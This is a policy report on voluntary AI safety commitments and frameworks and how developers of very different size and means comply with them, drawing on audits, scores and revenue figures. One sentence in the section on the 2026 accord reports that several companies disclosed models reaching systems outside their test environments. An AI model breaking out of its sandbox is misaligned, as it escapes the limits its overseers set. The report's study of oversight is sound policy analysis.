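# Whether voluntary AI safety codes and standards work for developers with unequal safety resources

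## Voluntary codes, standards and developers of unequal means

Voluntary AI safety codes and standards are written rules that AI developers may choose to follow. They cover practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, reporting serious incidents and protecting a model's files from theft. Lawyers call such rules soft law, as opposed to the hard law of statutes and regulations. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce.

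AI developers range from companies with revenues of tens of billions of dollars to firms with almost nobody working on safety. A rule that costs a large company very little may take up a substantial part of a small company's budget. Makers of medicines and medical devices have faced the same problem for decades. Large manufacturers, small firms and university hospitals all work from shared texts such as Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the quality rules for drug trials, and Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the quality rules for drug production, as well as non-binding guidance from regulators.

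### Pledges, codes, standards and guidance

A pledge is a short public promise. Seven AI companies made one at the White House in July 2023. In September 2020, the chief executives of nine vaccine makers promised not to seek approval for a Covid-19 vaccine until a large trial had shown it was safe and effective. Signing a pledge takes few resources, and usually nobody is assigned to check whether the company keeps it.

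A code of practice is a set of written commitments, longer than a pledge, that a company may sign. The European Union has a code for general-purpose AI models, and the drug industry's international federation, the IFPMA, has one on how companies promote medicines to doctors. A company that formally agrees to a code or a pledge is called a signatory.

A standard is a published specification, usually from a standards body, that a firm may adopt. Some standards are certifiable, meaning an outside auditor can inspect the firm and issue a certificate if it conforms. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO 13485, on quality management at makers of medical devices. The firm pays for the audit and for the staff time to prepare for it, and in return gets a certificate that customers can verify.

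Regulatory guidance sets out what a public authority regards as good practice, without the force of law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which has long issued non-binding guidance, as an example. It also describes Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, which gives organisations that use AI detailed advice on internal governance and human involvement in decisions.

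Companies also write soft law for themselves, such as safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Some voluntary instruments have a legal backstop, which is a binding duty or sanction that reinforces them. The EU's AI Act is the backstop for the EU code, because signatories can use the code to show that they meet duties the Act imposes whether or not they sign.

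### The usual case for soft law, and against it

The argument for soft law starts from what Marchant calls the pacing problem, which is that AI develops faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it. Those who write a voluntary instrument can adopt it without formal rulemaking, revise it when it turns out badly, and try several versions at once. They can also cover risks outside any agency's remit and reach companies in other countries. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant recalled people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

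But some voluntary instruments are slower to develop than others. Brookings concedes that standards can take years and so may have no speed advantage over legislation. The engineering society IEEE launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and, according to Marchant, planned to finish its fourteen standards by the end of 2021. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force, though most of its duties apply later.

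The main objection to voluntary codes is that only careful developers comply with them. Marchant, who supports soft law as a second-best solution, accepts this. He adds that a company can use a voluntary scheme to appear to be addressing a problem it is ignoring, and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later collected 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Their count covers how the programmes were designed, so it does not show how many companies complied anyway.

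Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, concluded from the British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions that industry-led or voluntary initiatives are no substitute for public oversight by regulators with real enforcement powers. All of their cases come from fields regulated by statute, so they are weaker evidence of what a voluntary code can achieve where there is no law yet.

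The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came near danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. These companies are among the best-funded AI developers in the world, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the retreat.

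### How a voluntary instrument could change practice

A voluntary code can work by teaching firms that want to do safety work but do not know how, since they can copy methods that others have worked out. This should help small developers most, because they have the fewest specialists. It works only if the code is specific, because a developer that reads that AI should be "robust" does not learn which tests to run. Marchant complained in 2019 that most provisions of AI soft law were too general.

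A firm may also comply to improve its reputation or win customers. The Wi-Fi Alliance lets manufacturers put its logo on devices that meet agreed specifications for interoperability and security, and manufacturers have an obvious commercial reason to want the logo. The incentive is stronger when a gatekeeper controls something firms or researchers need, such as publication, funding or market access, and can make it depend on compliance. Marchant's best example is stem-cell research, where the top journals expect authors to show that they followed the agreed research standards. He also mentions insurers, some of which made risk management a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology. He admits that AI is a harder case because some guidelines would reduce a company's profit, for instance by keeping it from using AI to manipulate its customers.

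A company may also follow a voluntary text to meet a legal duty or to persuade government that none is needed. Marchant thinks standards for self-driving vehicles have a chance of working because the companies want to avoid formal regulation and its possible costs. Companies can also face pressure from courts, which may hold them liable for damage caused by ignoring principles that are well established in their industry. The motive to avoid regulation weakens when the threat of legislation fades, and it has little effect on a developer so small that it expects any future law to exempt it.

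### How unequal AI developers are

The gap in revenue is wide. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's, reportedly, at $65 billion by the end of July. The comparison favors Anthropic, which counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion when last measured. Mistral, the leading European developer, reached $400 million in early 2026, according to TIME (2026). It employs 1,000 people and hopes for €1 billion in revenue this year, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

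Estimates of computing power exist only for the top developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American laboratories and measures their chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. Its estimates span wide ranges because Epoch AI has to infer most of the figures from power capacity, spending and similar evidence.

Figures on safety staff are worse. The laboratories declined to give any for Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), so it uses estimates from Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.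 xAI did not reply, and the other three called the estimates too low but gave no numbers of their own. The Future of Life Institute also asked nine developers for the size of their technical safety teams. Five returned its survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

| Developer | Revenue, yearly rate | Computing power, end of 2025, in H100 equivalents (90% range) | Safety staff |
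|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over $40 billion | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | within Glass.ai's 373 |
| Google DeepMind | part of Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | within Glass.ai's 373 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion, reportedly | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 119, Glass.ai's estimate |
| Meta's AI laboratory | part of Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | named teams, gave no number |
| xAI | under $1 billion before SpaceX bought it | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | within Glass.ai's 373 |
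| Mistral | $400 million | no Epoch AI estimate | did not answer the survey |
| Z.ai | under $1 billion | no Epoch AI estimate | "10+", its own answer |
| DeepSeek | under $1 billion | no Epoch AI estimate | did not answer the survey |

Total computing power is also a poor guide to how much a developer devotes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, but Mint reports that it dissolved the team within a year.

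The survey gives some information about the access companies give outside evaluators, which test models before release. OpenAI reported that it had given some testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It listed the American and British government AI institutes and the nonprofit METR as testers with no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters for its testers and pays them for their time. Two of the companies said the longest continuous access they gave any tester was more than two weeks. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer.

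Smaller developers are largely absent from these sources. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) starts with the largest American companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of revenue, funding and staff, concentrates on firms that are near the frontier or commercially important, and the database leaves out even Alibaba for lack of data. There are no comparable figures on safety staff, computing power or outside testing for a developer with thirty employees, although the burden of a code matters most for such firms.

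### What safety work costs a small firm

Suppose a safety programme costs 5 million euros a year regardless of the developer's size. A developer that earns 10 billion euros a year would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the programme, while one that earns 20 million would spend 25%, probably more than it can afford. At Mistral's reported revenue, the programme would take about 1.5%. Revenue is only a rough measure of means, since young AI companies live partly on investors' money, but the Mistral figure suggests that a company far smaller than OpenAI could still afford the programme.

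Real safety programmes have a fixed cost, F, and a cost that grows, V. For a developer with revenue R, the burden is (F + V) / R. Developers publish little about what safety work costs them, so any split between F and V has to be based on the nature of the tasks.

A developer of any size pays about the same to write a safety framework, set up a channel for whistleblowers, learn what a code requires, prepare for a first audit and maintain an emergency roster. Keeping someone at work for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on forty-hour weeks, whether the product has a thousand users or a billion, though having staff on call at home is cheaper. Z.ai, with its "10+" safety engineers, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a round-the-clock roster and has held a live drill.

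The costs of monitoring for misuse, handling complaints and running safety filters on each request grow with use. Other costs grow with the danger of the model. A developer whose model might help someone build a biological weapon needs specialist testers, perhaps trials with human participants, and strong protection against theft. It also has to repeat much of the testing with every major release.

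A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Z.ai earns a small fraction of what OpenAI earns, but Epoch AI ranks its GLM-5.3 first for cyber capability among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. That puts it about six or seven months behind the best closed models. Relief from paperwork would help a firm like Z.ai with little risk to the public, but relief from testing for cyber attacks would remove the check where the risk is high. A threshold based only on size does not distinguish between these two kinds of relief.

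### Capacity, willingness and fit

A developer may have a poor safety record because it lacks the capacity to do better, meaning the staff, money, computing power, expertise and outside help it can put into safety work. The record may also reflect willingness, which is how far the developer wants to do that work, whatever its capacity, or fit, which is whether the code or standard suits its business. Mistral, for example, helps customers run its models on their own infrastructure, and a commitment to monitor users' conversations for misuse makes little sense for a model that runs where its developer cannot see it.

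Large companies also argue that some safety practices do not fit their case. The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether, before releasing their current model, they had fine-tuned it on dangerous tasks to find out how much harm it could do if misused. OpenAI answered that it had not done so for GPT-5.5. It considered the test appropriate for models whose weights it releases, since outsiders can retrain those, and had run it on its open-weight model gpt-oss. That may be a sound technical judgement or a convenient one, but OpenAI plainly had the means to run the test.

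A low score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The Institute's reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, no published safety framework at DeepSeek, and a leadership at Mistral that plays down the risks of advanced AI. But xAI had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so if it has few safety staff, that is more likely a choice than a constraint. A small safety team therefore doesn't prove that a developer lacks resources. Firms also score higher for disclosure. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a firm with no staff free to complete it loses marks regardless of its safety practices.

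Comparisons over time or between firms can help explain why some developers do not comply with a voluntary commitment. If small developers start to comply once they get free tools or advice, lack of capacity was at least part of the problem. If companies with ample resources ignore the same commitment, unwillingness is the more likely explanation, unless the commitment does not suit their products either. It is a sign of poor fit when a firm skips the prescribed step but controls the same risk another way.

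Comparing signatories with other developers is less reliable than it looks because of the selection effect, a difference between members and non-members of a scheme that existed before the members joined. Developers that already test their models have the least to lose by promising to test them, so the promise may not be the reason for their good record afterwards. Only a record of what they did before signing can show whether the promise changed anything.

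## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments are an early case of companies with very different resources making essentially the same promises, since the sixteen signatories ranged from Apple and Microsoft to start-ups such as Cohere and Stability AI.

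### The eight commitments

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. They promised to:

- red-team their models, meaning attack them to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyber attacks, self-replication and bias
- share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
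- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run a copy) by limiting access and watching for insider threats
- offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated audio and images, with a watermark or a record of origin, and provide tools for detecting them
- publish each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, along with the results of safety tests
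- do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and empower their trust and safety teams
- support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers, students and the public to understand the technology.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the text did not explain how a company should decide whether to release a model's weights to the public. Meta had already released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the other companies were more reluctant. The text also did not explain how the results of red-teaming should affect a decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its promise to test. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear how much force the commitments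 would have without legislation.

### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

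This matters most for developers behind the frontier. Under the July wording, a company whose best model was much weaker than GPT-4 could have released several improved models without any of them being covered. The September wording covered its next improved model even if competitors already sold better ones. The change removed an effective exemption for weaker developers, and the White House did not replace it with any relief for small companies, so Cohere made the same commitments as Google on red-teaming, bounties and an insider-threat programme.

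### How the audit worked

The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, with two to seven per commitment. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it.

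For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers looked for evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it met the indicator. Adobe, for example, reported internal red-teaming of its image generator Firefly but did not make clear which risks it tested for, so it got no point.

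Two of the researchers scored every combination independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the audit's average rate, would agree about half the time, so this agreement was only moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to decide what a company must do to "protect children".

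### Scores by signing round and Forum membership

The companies' average score on the 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 36.7% (Inflection), 83.3% (OpenAI) |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.7% (Adobe, Stability AI), 53.3% (IBM) |
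| Signed July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple only |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% | 66.7% (Amazon, Meta), 83.3% (OpenAI) |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% | 13.3% (Apple), 53.3% (IBM) |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry safety association for the most advanced AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it five days after the first White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members took the top six places in the audit.

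Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 later belonged to the Forum, so the effects of signing early and of membership are hard to separate. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, no higher than the lowest scores from the September round. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did little on its own.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum also raised companies' scores directly. Wang and colleagues based credit for two indicators largely on membership: sharing information with other companies, and taking part in a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of the gap has some other cause.

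The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may have learned something from it. But its founders were already leading developers with an interest in safety testing when they set it up. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, which the audit can't test because it has no earlier scores.

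### Company size explains little of the spread

The richest companies did not score highest, which suggests that a lack of resources was not the main obstacle. Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, scored 80%. Nvidia and Apple, which were among the most valuable companies in the world at the end of 2024, scored 50% and 13%.

| Commitment | All 16 | Anthropic | Cohere | Nvidia | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
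| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reports from outsiders | 34% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Marking AI content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% | 71% | 86% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

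The audit gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The abstract's 17% counts Palantir as zero, as does the text, which lists it among eleven companies with no points. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The overall average is about 53% either way.

Of the ten companies outside the Forum, four were start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) and six were large listed companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce). In the audit's tables, the start-ups average about 39% and the listed companies about 42%. Within the Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all of which had far more money. The high scorers, whatever their size, all build frontier models.

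The individual indicators give some sign that companies were less likely to meet commitments that took more resources. All ten non-members published their models' capabilities, which takes few resources and is also good advertising. Only Nvidia among them got the point for internal red-teaming, and none got the point for publishing safety evaluations. A small company might well skip these because it has no specialists to do the testing, but IBM, Salesforce and Apple could have hired them.

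Salesforce also lost a point that would have cost it little to earn. It already paid outsiders to report security flaws through a bug bounty programme, and cited this as evidence that it had kept its commitment. Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Salesforce had either not extended the programme to those systems or not said that it had, and neither failure seems to be due to a shortage of money.

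The start-ups may still have lacked capacity. Cohere and Nvidia both scored zero on protecting weights, possibly for different reasons, and the auditors did not ask companies why they fell short.

### Commitments that did not fit the business

Some companies scored low partly because the commitments did not fit their business. Wang and colleagues point out that strict security for model weights makes little sense for companies that largely do not develop models. A company that mainly builds products on other developers' models has few weights of its own to steal. The White House had asked companies with very different roles to make the same commitments. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Salesforce sells business software, and Scale AI supplies training data.

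The scoring handled this problem unevenly. The researchers gave eight companies full credit for marking AI-generated content, worth four of the 30 points, because they did not make audio or image models. Anthropic was one of the eight, and would score 77% without those four indicators. Companies with few model weights to protect generally got no such allowance and scored zero for protecting them. The audit therefore somewhat overstates the performance of developers that work only with text, and probably understates that of companies that develop few models.

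The eight companies that made audio or image models still averaged about 84% on marking content, higher than the average for all sixteen companies on any other commitment. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with a technical standard for documenting where an image or recording came from. This fits the idea that companies follow a commitment more readily when a specific method exists. But these six had helped to run the coalition, so they may have intended to use its standard anyway. Apple, which does not belong to the coalition, scored zero on marking content.

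The researchers recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its place in the supply chain. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments against sexual images made or shared without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

### What the audit could not measure

The audit scored what companies disclosed, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to disclose anything. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient evidence, so the company may still have acted. Security practices are the hardest to score this way, because a company that describes in detail how it guards its weights may help a thief. The low average on protecting weights could therefore exaggerate how badly the companies protected them. Complete secrecy was not necessary, though, since for each of the three indicators at least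 one company disclosed enough to meet it.

Scores could also be too high. The researchers relied on companies' own statements and did not use leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company could score well by describing a practice it carried out poorly. They also gave companies credit for good steps that their other conduct undercut. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

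Apple had about five months between signing and the end of the audit period, while every other company had more than fifteen. The shorter time may partly explain Apple's score of 13%, but it does not explain why Nvidia, which had as much time as Cohere, scored only seven points higher than Apple.

The audit's most serious gap is that it has no baseline scores from before July 2023. Its search tool also looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of that year, so a practice adopted in March 2023 could count towards a promise made in July. The scores measure how far public conduct matched the commitments at the end of 2024, but not how much of that conduct the commitments caused. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to make clear what they changed.

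An earlier check by MIT Technology Review has the same weakness, because its evidence also came from the companies themselves. After one year, its reporter Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

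### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed a new voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The executives' companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023 and scored above average in the audit, did not sign the new accord.

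The accord is two pages long and narrower than the 2023 text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should then receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

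The outside auditor is the main advance on 2023, when no one was responsible for checking. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by government or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could pass their audits after testing for different things. The auditors report to the board, and none of the press accounts mentions a duty to publish their findings, so outsiders might have no more evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

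The accord also isn't backed by law. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted on the day of the signing that it raised questions about enforcement. Trump called it morally binding, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the measures into law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the companies as committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required".

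The accord states that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, but the four layers apply to frontier developers, and the press accounts mention no less demanding version for smaller developers. A firm with thirty employees would struggle to set up a separate internal checking team and an independent board committee.

The White House's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it also commissioned the President's council of science advisers to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

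On 3 December the task force met the signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it had bought. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards were to follow by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee was weaker, as the companies said only that they "will aim" to have it meet by the same January date to review compliance.

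## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

In 2023 the White House asked companies to test their models but did not tell them what to do if a test revealed a serious danger. The British and South Korean governments tried to fill this gap at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, announcing that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework that named the risks it would not accept and explained what it would do if a model came close to them.

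### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the eight numbered commitments. Developers promised to assess the severe risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, while training it. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

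A threshold usually describes something a model might be able to do. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a threshold from Meta that describes a model able to carry out an entire cyber attack on a large company's network without human help, even if the company had installed every security update and used multi-factor authentication.

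The Seoul text makes no allowance for small developers. Every signatory promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work and to follow much the same practices as the White House list, including red-teaming and protection against insider threats. But the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer well behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and so needs no framework. The White House had closed a similar loophole in its commitments in September 2023.

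Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, but they have to publish the changes and their reasons. They also choose their own thresholds, so two companies can both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

### Who published a framework

The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris, to publish their safety frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. More organisations had joined by 7 February, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the total reached twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks, shows which signatories published one.

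| Type of organisation | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia (US); Naver (South Korea) | IBM (US), Samsung (South Korea) |
| Large dedicated AI developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (US) | none |
| Smaller AI developers | Magic (US), Cohere (Canada) | Inflection AI (US), Mistral (France), 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu AI (China) |
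| Emirati organisations | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

Six of the eight large listed companies published a framework, but only two of the seven smaller developers did. Nationality also seems to matter. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries and none of the three from China. The effect of size is hard to separate from that of country because there are so few signatories and three of the five smaller developers that did not publish are based in China.

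A shortage of staff cannot fully explain why some companies did not keep the commitment. Magic and Cohere wrote frameworks, while the far larger IBM and Samsung did not write the kind they had promised. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for its on-device AI. These documents may suit the two companies' products better than a framework about catastrophic risks, which suggests that the commitment was a poor fit for them.

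Small developers can now also get help writing a framework. The nonprofit METR has drafted an example for developers that have not yet reached the frontier, and it offers to talk to laboratories working on their own frameworks, according to its *Published company policies*. A template lowers the cost of writing the document, but the developer still has to pay for the tests it describes.

The Chinese signatories may have seen less need for a framework because they answer to a different regulator. The Future of Life Institute explains in its index that Chinese rules already require AI providers to remove unlawful content, retrain the models that produced it and report to the authorities. But those rules do not directly address catastrophic risks, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. By June 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework. Neither had Mistral, although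 it has also signed the EU's code of practice, which asks for one. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published frameworks either, but they made no commitment in Seoul to do so.

Some companies that did publish were late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released its final version in August. METR still listed Nvidia as missing after xAI's draft was out, and added Nvidia's document in a later version of the list, so Nvidia was probably the last of the twelve to publish, counting xAI's draft. It may have missed the deadline by very little.

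Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the commitment, either. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. Meta and xAI had written something by then, but Mistral had not.

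### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues, who did it for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (including security and safeguards against misuse), and governance (who decides and who checks).

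A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it covered the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than vague ones, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
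|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
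| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

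The two start-ups, Magic and Cohere, are both in the bottom three, so smaller developers seem to write weaker frameworks. But among the larger companies, having more money did not lead to a better framework. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, below Naver and far below G42. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" in its framework without naming them, although naming them would have required no extra resources.

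Cohere's low score is also partly due to its decision to leave out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk that a model might act or copy itself autonomously. The company considers the research on these risks immature. That might be a reasonable conclusion for a company that builds business software on less powerful models, though it might also be a convenient one, since it means running fewer tests.

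### What weaker developers could copy

Stelling and colleagues also calculated how a framework would score if it combined the best provisions of all twelve. They took the weighted sum of the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. The total was 54%, three times the median. Because all the frameworks are public, Cohere could in theory go from 8% to 54% by adopting other companies' provisions.

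Many of the provisions worth copying come from outside the best-known laboratories. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. G42 promises a yearly external audit and has a management committee for AI risk. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Microsoft names the executives responsible for managing risks.

Copying would help most with governance, where the combined framework scores 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators learned long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies simply have not adopted these practices. The combined framework scores only 39% on risk analysis. Even the best-funded developers have no good method for deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring whether a model exceeds it, so a small firm has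 little to copy.

The 54% figure is not a realistic target for a small developer. A company can easily copy a sentence about annual audits, but it then has to pay an auditor every year. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The method probably inflates the figure slightly too, since taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion picks up any score that was too generous.

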